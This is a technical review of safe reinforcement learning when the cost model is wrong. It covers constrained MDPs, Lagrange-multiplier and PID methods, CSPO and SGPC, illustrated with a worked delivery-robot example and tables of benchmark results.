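# Constraint formulations for safe reinforcement learning when the cost model is wrong

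## Constrained decision problems and the ways a cost can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost that counts undesirable events such as collisions. The usual constraint is that the expected cost over a run must not exceed a fixed limit.

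The agent rarely knows the true cost, so it works from an estimate. The estimate may come from a learned predictor, a simulator or a hand-written cost function, and any of these can be wrong. Three approaches to limiting cost use the estimate in different ways, so the same error can affect them quite differently. A Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost with an adjustable weight. A trust region keeps each change of behaviour small, so that its effect on cost stays roughly predictable. Unsafe-policy exclusion learns a representation of dangerous behaviour and steers the agent away from it.

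### Policies, values and critics

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). That probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return,

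J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows π. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action over the policy's average behaviour in that state. Cost has its own versions of all three, and a positive cost advantage means the action leads to more expected cost than the policy's average action in that state.

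Advantages matter because they connect one policy to the next. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build on an identity that reads, for cost,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1 − γ),

where J_C is the expected discounted cost and A_C the cost advantage under the old policy π. The average runs over the states and actions that the new policy π′ visits. That is the catch, since the agent has data from the old policy and none yet from the new one.

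Realistic problems are usually too large for these functions to be computed exactly, so the agent learns them. A critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts future return, and a cost critic predicts future cumulative cost. Most critics learn by temporal differences. For a cost critic, this means training moves the prediction for a state and action towards the cost just observed plus γ times the critic's prediction for the next step. An error in the next step's prediction therefore causes an error in the current one.

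The source of the data also matters. On-policy methods learn from runs of the current policy. Off-policy methods also reuse runs of earlier or different policies, which reduces the amount of new data needed, but the critic must then estimate the value of actions from data that the current policy did not generate. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the environment. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) points out that if the cost limit applies during data collection as well as afterwards, on-policy methods respect it automatically because the constrained policy is the one that acts, while off-policy methods have no such assurance.

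### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s,a) and a cost limit d to the ordinary process. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

An unconstrained finite decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state, but once a constraint is added, the best policy may have to randomise. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes that the Bellman optimality equations, which let one solve the unconstrained problem backwards from its end, also no longer hold. The classical approach is to search over occupancy measures instead of policies.

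The occupancy measure q(s,a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair. Reward and cost are both simple weighted sums of it, so the CMDP becomes a linear program:

- maximise Σ q(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs;
- subject to Σₐ q(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) q(s′,a′) for every state s, where μ is the distribution of starting states and the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′;
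- with q(s,a) ≥ 0;
- and Σ q(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) d.

The second line is flow conservation, which requires the time spent in a state to equal the time that arrives there from the start or from other states. Lines two and three describe a polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the occupancy measures of all policies. The last line is the budget, which cuts through this region. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as one extra linear inequality whose multiplier is the price of the constraint. Dividing a solution by the total for each state turns it back into a policy: π(a|s) = q(s,a) / Σₐ q(s,a). This policy depends only on the current state, but that restriction rules out no occupancy measures, because every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy of this kind. *Constrained discounted Markov decision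 processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) restates this result in a very general setting.

The factor 1−γ is easy to overlook, but it changes what a cost limit means. Achiam and colleagues measure cost as a discounted total. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, multiply that total by 1−γ, which gives something closer to an average per step. With γ = 0.99, the same numerical limit is a hundred times stricter under the first convention than under the second.

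### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

Even if the cost estimate were perfect and the agent met its limit exactly, single runs could still cost far more than the limit, because the limit applies only to the average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, but one episode in ten incurs four times that limit. The rarer the high-cost runs are, the higher their cost can be. *BCPPO* (2026) shows that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs may incur any cost L in the rest, as long as 0.05L stays within the budget. A budget of 25 therefore allows an L of 500.

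Tetteh and Fleming also measured the effect in policies from five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost was over the limit as well, so those results show weak enforcement as much as a hidden tail. The exception was Constrained Policy Optimization on a task called PointGoal1, where the mean cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

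The average also runs over starting states. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that a limit on expected cost allows any particular state to be unsafe as long as other states offset it, and does not identify which states are unsafe. They use emergency braking as an example. A car that can slow by at most 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the obstacle is closer than that, no policy avoids the collision, and they call such a state infeasible. A sensible requirement would demand safety from every feasible state, but the expected limit averages feasible and infeasible states together.

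Other constraints are available. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the field into seven.

| Formulation | What the policy must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average discounted cost of an episode stays within a limit |
| State constraint | The average discounted number of visits to unsafe states stays within a limit |
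| Joint chance constraint | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode stays within a limit |
| Expected instantaneous cost | The average cost at each time step stays within that step's limit |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | The discounted cost of the episode stays within a limit with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, fixed limit | The cost at every step stays within one limit with probability 1 |
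| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, varying limit | The cost at every step stays within that step's limit with probability 1 |

Wachi and colleagues prove several relations among these formulations. Setting each step's threshold to the remaining budget, which depends on the cost already incurred, turns a cumulative limit into a limit on each step. The fourth formulation therefore covers the first two, and the seventh covers the fifth and sixth. The joint chance constraint is hard to handle directly. But the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so an undiscounted limit on that number is a safe but conservative substitute. The almost-sure versions are usually safer but earn less reward. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys the methods that enforce limits state by state.

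Nearly half of the works that Wachi and colleagues catalogue nonetheless use the first formulation, largely because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward, so the same methods apply to both. Most of the evidence on faulty cost estimates also comes from work that uses this formulation.

### Where the errors enter

In the linear program, the transition probabilities P appear in the flow equations and the cost function c appears in the budget constraint. Either can be wrong. The program doesn't need a critic, because a solver that knows P and c can calculate the total cost directly. When the problem is too large for that, a critic estimates the total cost, and this estimate can also be wrong. Cost-model misspecification is a systematic gap between the cost that the agent optimises against and the true cost, whether the error comes from P, c or the critic.

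**Errors in the critic.** Some errors are noise. An expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, but *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in practice one averages over a finite number. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, where one episode in ten is costly, a batch of ten episodes has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of containing no costly episode, which gives a measured cost of zero. Other errors are bias, meaning that they are consistently in one direction. Noise can turn into bias because a policy that seeks actions with low predicted cost tends to pick those whose cost the critic underestimates by chance.

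**Errors in the environment model.** The cost assigned to each event may be exactly right while the predicted chance of the event is wrong. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, describe how this happens in physical systems as parts wear, sensors lose calibration and conditions drift. A policy that met its cost limit in the original system may then both earn less reward and exceed the limit.

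*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tests separately how a faulty model and a faulty safety signal affect a planner. The planner tries out action sequences in an internal model and checks each against margin functions, which give the distance to an obstacle or a boundary. In some conditions, a neural network had to extrapolate the margins from half of the workspace, or random noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 corrupted the exact distances. In another, the margins were exact but the internal model had the speed wrong by 80%. Faulty margins made the planner overcautious, while the faulty model made it confidently violate every constraint several times over. This difference may not generalize, because the experiment used one simulated environment with five random seeds, and margins that consistently overstated distances would also cause collisions. But the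 experiment does show that even exact margins do not protect the planner when the model's predictions are wrong.

**Errors in the cost function** are errors about what counts as harm, and improving the critic or the simulator does not remove them. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) questions two common assumptions, that the designer knows the cost function and that total cost is a sum over single steps. Safety is hard to quantify exactly, and a sequence of actions can be harmful even when no single action in it is.

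*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) offers a useful classification. It sorts nine faulty reward functions, built across four simulated environments, into three types. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to measure the right concept. A scope error measures over too small a domain, as when a city monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. One of the paper's traffic simulations rewarded high average speed instead of low average commuting time. Small models learned to merge cars onto the highway smoothly, but larger ones learned to raise the average speed by stopping some cars from merging.

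For costs under a limit, a slightly different division is more convenient.

In a scale error, every cost is off by the same factor. Mismatched units can cause this even when the judgement about harm is correct. Tetteh and Fleming's tasks limit the undiscounted total to 25 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps, but the implementations train their value functions on discounted totals. A policy that incurs 0.025 per step reaches 25 by the end of a 1,000-step episode. Its discounted total at γ = 0.99 is about 2.5, so anyone who compared that figure with the limit would wrongly conclude that the policy had used a tenth of its budget.

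*Ranking.* The cost function puts actions or policies in the wrong order of danger.

An *omission* occurs when the cost function assigns no cost to some harm. This is an extreme ranking error, in which a dangerous action ties with harmless ones, but it deserves a separate name because nothing in the data shows that a cost is missing.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The first is multiplication by a positive constant. The second is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for some function Φ of the state. The third, redistribution over next states, shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected value. An agent that only maximises reward loses nothing under any of them.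 When the same operations are applied to cost, multiplication by k multiplies every policy's expected cost by k. Potential shaping shifts every policy's expected cost by the same constant, because the added terms cancel along a run and leave only −Φ at the starting state. Only redistribution leaves the expected cost J_C unchanged. The first two operations can therefore put an unsafe policy under the limit even though they preserve the order of policies.

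### Feasibility and direction

A constrained learner therefore asks two things of its cost estimate. The feasibility estimate decides whether the policy currently meets the limit. The direction estimate decides which change of policy would raise or lower cost. The update rule of Achiam and colleagues displays both in one line. A new policy π must satisfy

J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy, the states in the average come from π_k and the actions from π. The first term is a level, which the agent can measure by running its current policy. The second consists of cost advantages, which normally come from a critic.

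Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that bias and scale in the reward estimate do not change which policy is best, whereas the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit. A small negative bias in that estimate can therefore make the policy unsafe, and a positive one makes it needlessly cautious. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, similarly argue that a reward critic only needs to rank actions correctly, while a cost critic that ranks them correctly but underestimates cost can still let an unsafe policy satisfy the constraint. Both arguments hold for an error that is the same everywhere. A bias that differs between actions can also make the ranking wrong, for both reward and cost.

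The estimates of total cost and of cost advantages can fail separately. If a cost critic reads 5 too low for every state and action, the error cancels in the difference Q − V. The cost advantages are then correct, but the policy appears 5 units safer than it is. Conversely, an on-policy agent may measure its total cost accurately from many runs but have a critic that confuses which actions caused it. The agent then correctly detects that it is over the limit but changes the wrong behaviour. A faulty cost function is worse than either failure because the same recorded costs are used to measure the total and to train the critic. More runs make both estimates more precise but do not correct the error in the recorded costs.

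### A worked example

The errors are easy to follow in a problem small enough to solve by hand. A delivery robot chooses once whether to walk, run, or take a shortcut through a busy area, and then the episode ends.

| Action | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 0 |
| Run | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 1 |

With a single step there is no discounting and no next state, so J and J_C are the expected reward and expected cost of the decision. If the robot runs with probability p and takes the shortcut with probability q, its expected reward is p + 2q and its expected cost is p + q, which must not exceed the limit of 0.2.

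Running is never worthwhile, because the shortcut earns twice the reward at the same cost. The correct policy therefore never runs (p = 0), takes the shortcut as often as the limit allows (q = 0.2), and otherwise walks, for an expected reward of 0.4. It has to randomise because walking is the only single action within the limit, and walking earns nothing. The limit bounds only the expected cost, so on average one trip in five still incurs a cost of 1, which is five times the limit.

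We now replace the true costs with three faulty models. Model A halves every cost, Model B halves only the shortcut's cost, and Model C sets the shortcut's cost to zero. The faulty numbers could also represent a critic that has converged to wrong values or a simulator that makes the shortcut look safer than it is. The next table gives each model's costs and its two estimates for the correct policy.

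| Cost model | Walk | Run | Shortcut | Feasibility estimate | Cost advantages (walk, run, shortcut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1, 0.9, 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Model A is wrong only in scale. The policy appears to use half its budget when it has used all of it, but the advantages keep their signs and order. Model B gives the same feasibility estimate, 0.1, so the total alone cannot distinguish it from A. It differs in direction, because it makes running look more dangerous than the shortcut when the two are equally dangerous. Model C omits a cost. Walking and the shortcut have the same cost advantage, so the cost signal gives no reason to prefer either, and further episodes on the shortcut would only record more zero costs.

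## The standard cost constraint enforced with a Lagrange multiplier

The most common way to enforce a cost limit is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Training raises λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit.

The right penalty coefficient differs from task to task, although a fixed one would be simpler. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited the average motor torque of simulated robots to 25%. With the same fixed coefficient of 0.1, a walking robot used 13.6% and a swimming robot used 32.8%.

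### The two updates

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for a policy that maximises L and a multiplier λ that minimises it. If the policy's cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ reduces L, while if the cost is under the limit, lowering λ reduces L. The policy and multiplier can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or where λ has fallen to zero because the policy meets the limit without a penalty.

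For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Move the policy's parameters in the direction ∇J − λ∇J_C, where ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)), where Ĵ_C is the feasibility estimate and η is a step size.

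Step 2 needs a direction estimate, and step 3 needs a feasibility estimate. Tessler and colleagues train a single critic on r − λc and change λ more slowly than the policy, because their convergence proof treats λ as nearly constant while the policy adapts to it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly. They also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not cause an excessively large step.

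### Why a suitable price exists

It isn't obvious that any multiplier λ leads to the best policy within the limit. For a given λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. D(λ) is an upper bound on the reward that a policy within the limit can earn, because the penalty term in L is zero or positive for such a policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best reward achievable within the limit.

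A finite CMDP can be written as a linear program, so it has no duality gap if it has a solution. Continuous problems need a further argument because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

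Their proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limits, and a classical theorem then gives a zero gap. The set of occupancy measures is convex, which they take from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. So given the best policies for two sets of limits, some third policy has an occupancy measure halfway between theirs. Its reward and costs are also halfway between theirs, so the best reward for the halfway limits is at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for any other weighting, which establishes concavity.

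A neural network cannot represent every policy, so in practice a duality gap remains. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap by a multiple of ε/(1−γ), where ε measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. The result also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a non-zero gap when the environment model is uncertain.

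Even with a zero duality gap, the optimal multiplier may not determine the optimal policy. In the delivery robot's problem, the optimal multiplier is 2. After the penalty, the shortcut has a reward of 2 − 2 = 0, the same as walking, while running has a reward of −1. Any mixture of walking and the shortcut is therefore equally good at that multiplier, and only the cost limit determines that the shortcut's share should be 0.2. The robot should always take the shortcut if the multiplier is 1.99 and always walk if it is 2.01.

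### Why training swings around the limit

The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it tends to arrive late. Suppose the robot never runs and adjusts its shortcut probability q gradually. Each unit of q earns 2 and costs λ, so q changes at the rate 2 − λ. The price changes at the rate α(q − 0.2), where α is its learning rate. Combining the two gives

q″ = −α(q − 0.2),

where q″ is the acceleration of q. This is the equation of a spring without friction. Unless the robot starts exactly at the solution, its cost cycles around 0.2 indefinitely. The price keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

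Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained neural-network policies. They note that the ordinary multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, since λ is a running sum of past violations. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillation somewhat, but the robot's reward and cost are both linear in q and provide no damping. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify a related problem with the multiplier. With the policy held fixed, L is linear in λ, so the exact best response is to set λ to zero when the cost is below the limit and to its maximum allowed value when the cost is above it.

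Old data can make the overshoot worse. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that frequent multiplier updates from a large pool of samples, many from earlier policies, caused significant overshoot. Using only fresh samples avoids this but makes each estimate noisier.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard engineering method. It sets the price directly:

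λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess over the limit, Ĵ_C − d, and I is the running sum of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. The three K values weight these terms, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary method.

The proportional term supplies the missing damping. If the robot's multiplier includes an extra β(q − 0.2), the equation becomes q″ = −βq′ − α(q − 0.2), where q′ is the rate of change of q, and the oscillations die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier as soon as cost starts to climb, even below the limit. The integral term is still needed to hold the multiplier at 2 when cost settles at the limit, because the other two terms are zero there.

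The experiments used Safety Gym, simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Raising the integral gain also suppressed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

Later results are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID lowered the mean cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the average cost on the CarPush task was 35 with a derivative gain of 1 and 121 with a gain of 0.001. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once and found fairly stable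 behaviour only in a narrow range of settings. PID can clearly damp the swings, but a designer has to find the right gains, and they don't seem to transfer well between problems.

### Errors in the feasibility estimate

Suppose the cost estimate Ĵ_C used to update the multiplier λ is lower than the true cost J_C by b, so that Ĵ_C = J_C − b. The multiplier stops moving when the estimate equals the limit d, which happens when the true cost is d + b. With a limit of 25 and an estimate that is 5 too low, the policy settles at a true cost of 30. An estimate that is 5 too high leaves it at 20, usually with less reward. This holds whenever the limit binds, meaning that λ stays above zero.

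PID control does not change the cost at which the policy settles. The integral term keeps changing until the estimated excess cost is zero, and a constant estimation error cancels out of the derivative term. Better damping therefore reduces oscillation, but the policy still settles at the wrong cost. Random errors matter less because they largely average out in the integral term.

A barrier penalty gives some protection against cost estimates that are too low. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, object that the Lagrangian method acts only after a violation, and they add a penalty that grows as the estimated cost approaches the limit. Over most of the safe region the penalty is −(1/τ) log(d − Ĵ_C), where τ sets how late it takes effect. With τ = 10 and correct costs, this penalty alone would stop the robot at a cost of 0.15,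 so an estimate up to 0.05 too low would not take the policy over the limit. But the barrier and the constraint use the same estimate, so a larger error still causes a violation, and the margin reduces reward when the estimate is right.

The size of b depends on where the estimate comes from. Tessler and colleagues and Stooke and colleagues update the multiplier using the costs of actual runs. In off-policy methods, a critic often supplies the estimate. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes the usual version, which compares d with the critic's average prediction over states from the replay buffer, a store of past experience. Any bias in the critic then directly affects b. Cost critics tend to underestimate costs, which is why some methods use upper-confidence estimates.

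### Errors in the direction estimate

If the feasibility estimate comes from real runs and is accurate, but the direction estimate multiplies every cost by a factor k, the policy update becomes ∇J − λk∇J_C. Only the product λk matters, so the multiplier settles at 1/k times its usual value and the resulting policy is the same as with correct costs. Stooke and colleagues make the equivalent point that scaling every reward by ρ scales the optimal multiplier by ρ without changing the optimal policy.

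The error still affects training. If the modelled costs are half their true size, the multiplier has to grow twice as large, and the policy may spend longer over the limit as it grows. Stooke and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Multiplying rewards by 10 or by 0.1 changed training dramatically without the rescaling but hardly at all with it. The rescaling should also cancel an error that scales every cost by the same factor, because such an error changes only the length of the cost gradient, not its direction.

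If the direction estimate assigns no cost to a harmful action, no multiplier can discourage that action, because any multiplier times zero is zero. The measured cost stays above the limit, so the multiplier rises without bound.

Tessler and colleagues train the policy on a guiding penalty that may differ from the real constraint, but update the multiplier using the real constraint. They prove that training reaches a policy within the limit if every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real constraint. When the guiding penalty is a modelled cost, this means that minimizing the modelled cost alone must lead to a safe policy. In their torque experiments, the guiding penalty was a discounted sum and the real constraint was an average. Final torque on six robots ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% against a limit of 25%, so the substitution worked approximately.

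### The robot with a multiplier

The delivery robot illustrates both kinds of error. Suppose first that the faulty model supplies both estimates. Model A halves every cost, so the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.4 and the modeled cost is 0.2, exactly at the limit. Model B halves only the shortcut's cost and leads to the same policy. The true cost is 0.4 in both cases, so b is 0.2. It was only 0.1 for the correct policy, because the error grows with the use of the shortcut. Model C gives the shortcut no cost, so the robot always takes it. The modeled cost is then zero, the multiplier falls to zero, and the true cost is 1.0.

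Next, suppose the robot sets the price from the true costs of its trips but still uses the faulty model to choose actions.

| Cost model | True cost, feasibility from the model | Final price | True cost, feasibility measured | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Rises without bound |

Measurement corrects A and B but not C, as Tessler and colleagues' condition predicts. Under A and B, only walking has a modelled cost of zero, and walking is safe. Under C, the shortcut also has a modelled cost of zero.

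Model B does no damage here only because running was never worthwhile. If running earned 3 instead of 1, the best policy would run with probability 0.2 and earn 0.6. Model B makes the shortcut appear to earn more reward per unit of cost, so the robot would take it instead and earn 0.4. Measured feasibility would still hold the cost at 0.2 but would not recover the lost reward.

All of this assumes that the measurements record the true cost. If nobody logs collisions in the busy area, the multiplier falls to zero, and the designer doesn't even get the warning that a constantly rising multiplier would give.

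### Scaling the correction by sensitivity

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the delay in the multiplier. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization, starts from the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring cost back to the limit. If g is the excess over the limit and ∇g its gradient, that change is approximately

−g ∇g / ‖∇g‖².

The step needed to bring cost back to the limit is shorter where cost changes steeply with the parameters and longer where it is nearly flat. CSPO adds a penalty whose gradient reproduces a fraction α of this step. In effect, this raises the multiplier from λ to λ + αg/‖∇g‖², but only while the policy is over the limit. The added term resembles PID's proportional term, with a strength that adapts to the local slope. Because it is zero within the limit, the method has the same first-order solutions as the original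 problem.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Five reward running or swimming but penalise excessive speed, and four reward navigation around hazards. They compared it with 11 other methods, using five random seeds, 10 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25. They set α to 0.85 for the speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

CSPO ended within the cost limit on all nine tasks, with costs from 4.8 to 24.5, and on the four navigation tasks it earned the highest reward of any method within the limit. On PointGoal, for example, it earned 23.8 at a cost of 23.7. PPO-Lag, which combines an ordinary multiplier with the on-policy algorithm PPO, earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. The PID version earned only 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, another sign that its gains need tuning. On HalfCheetah, however, the PID version stayed within the limit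 and earned more than CSPO, 2,798 compared with 2,008.

The paper also measures how many epochs of 20,000 steps a policy takes to return below the limit after a violation. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag on all nine tasks, taking 3.1 epochs against 7.1 on PointGoal and 8.2 against 26.3 on HalfCheetah. The comparison with APPO is a fairer test of the sensitivity scaling, because APPO adds a quadratic penalty without the scaling. CSPO recovered faster on six tasks and APPO on three, including HalfCheetah, where APPO took 3.2 epochs. Some of CSPO's leads were small, such as 4.2 epochs against 4.4 on CarGoal. The scaling seems to help more in navigation than in general.

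CSPO updates λ from measured cost, so a scale error in its critic does not change where training settles, but it does change the size of the correction. If the critic halves every cost advantage, the estimated gradient is half as long, and dividing by its squared length makes the extra step twice as large as intended. An omitted cost is a bigger problem, because the estimated gradient may be close to zero even though the policy is unsafe, and CSPO then takes larger steps in a direction that does not reduce the true cost. CSPO clips and smooths the scaling factor, which limits the size of these steps but cannot correct their direction. Belouadah and colleagues list the reliance on accurate cost gradients as a limitation.

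### Guiding the policy towards nearby lower-cost actions

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint), a method by Liu, Zhang and Cong, targets a different part of the oscillation. Once a policy is within the cost limit, the multiplier falls, and optimizing for reward can push the policy over the limit again. To counter this, SGPC adds a second, lasting pressure to stay within the limit.

During each policy update, the method takes the policy's proposed action in a sampled state and generates small random variations of it. It then picks the variation Δa that minimises

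0.1 ‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_C(s, a + Δa) − d),

where Q_C is the cost critic's prediction and ‖Δa‖₁ is the size of the change. Leaving the action alone is always one of the options. If a variation wins, the update pulls the policy towards it with a strength μ. This second multiplier grows whenever the search finds a better action and never decreases. The search affects only training, and the robot still carries out the policy's own action.

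The search uses the critic to identify which actions are over the limit, so a critic that underestimates cost would switch the guidance off too early. To counter this, SGPC subtracts an estimate of the critic's error, ĝ, from every prediction in the search. ĝ is the critic's average prediction over a batch of states minus the average discounted cost of the episodes in the current epoch. If the average prediction is 15 and the average discounted cost is 20, ĝ is −5 and every prediction rises by 5.

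This would be exact if the critic's error were the same everywhere and the two averages covered the same situations, but the batch contains states from all stages of past episodes, while the measured cost runs from the start of recent ones. A robot that starts at rest, for instance, cannot break a speed limit in its first few steps. Even a perfect critic would then predict more cost from a typical state in the batch than from the start, and the recentring would subtract the difference as if it were an error. Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge the mismatch and call the correction a "scalar centering heuristic".

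The recentring corrects only feasibility. It shifts all predictions equally, so it cannot repair a wrong ranking of actions or reveal an omitted cost. Under Model C, the shortcut's predicted cost is no higher than walking's, so the search would never return walking instead. The update of the main multiplier λ doesn't include the correction, because it uses the critic's raw predictions. That update also evaluates the adjusted action a + Δa instead of the action the policy would actually take, which is another reason it can underestimate cost. SGPC depends on μ to compensate for this.

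The experiments added SGPC to multiplier versions of SAC and TD3, two widely used off-policy algorithms. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a cost limit of 25, and five seeds. Training lasted 1 million steps on the first four tasks in the table and 3 million on the rest. Each table entry gives mean reward and then mean cost over 500 test episodes.

| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC-SGPC | TD3-Lag | TD3-SGPC |
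|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
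| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

SGPC lowered the mean cost in 15 of the 16 comparisons and stayed within the limit in all 16. It raised the reward on five tasks with SAC but lowered it on seven with TD3, often only slightly. In further tests on four of the tasks, with limits of 15 and 5, both SGPC versions met the limit every time. The ordinary multiplier versions exceeded the limit of 5 in six of eight cases.

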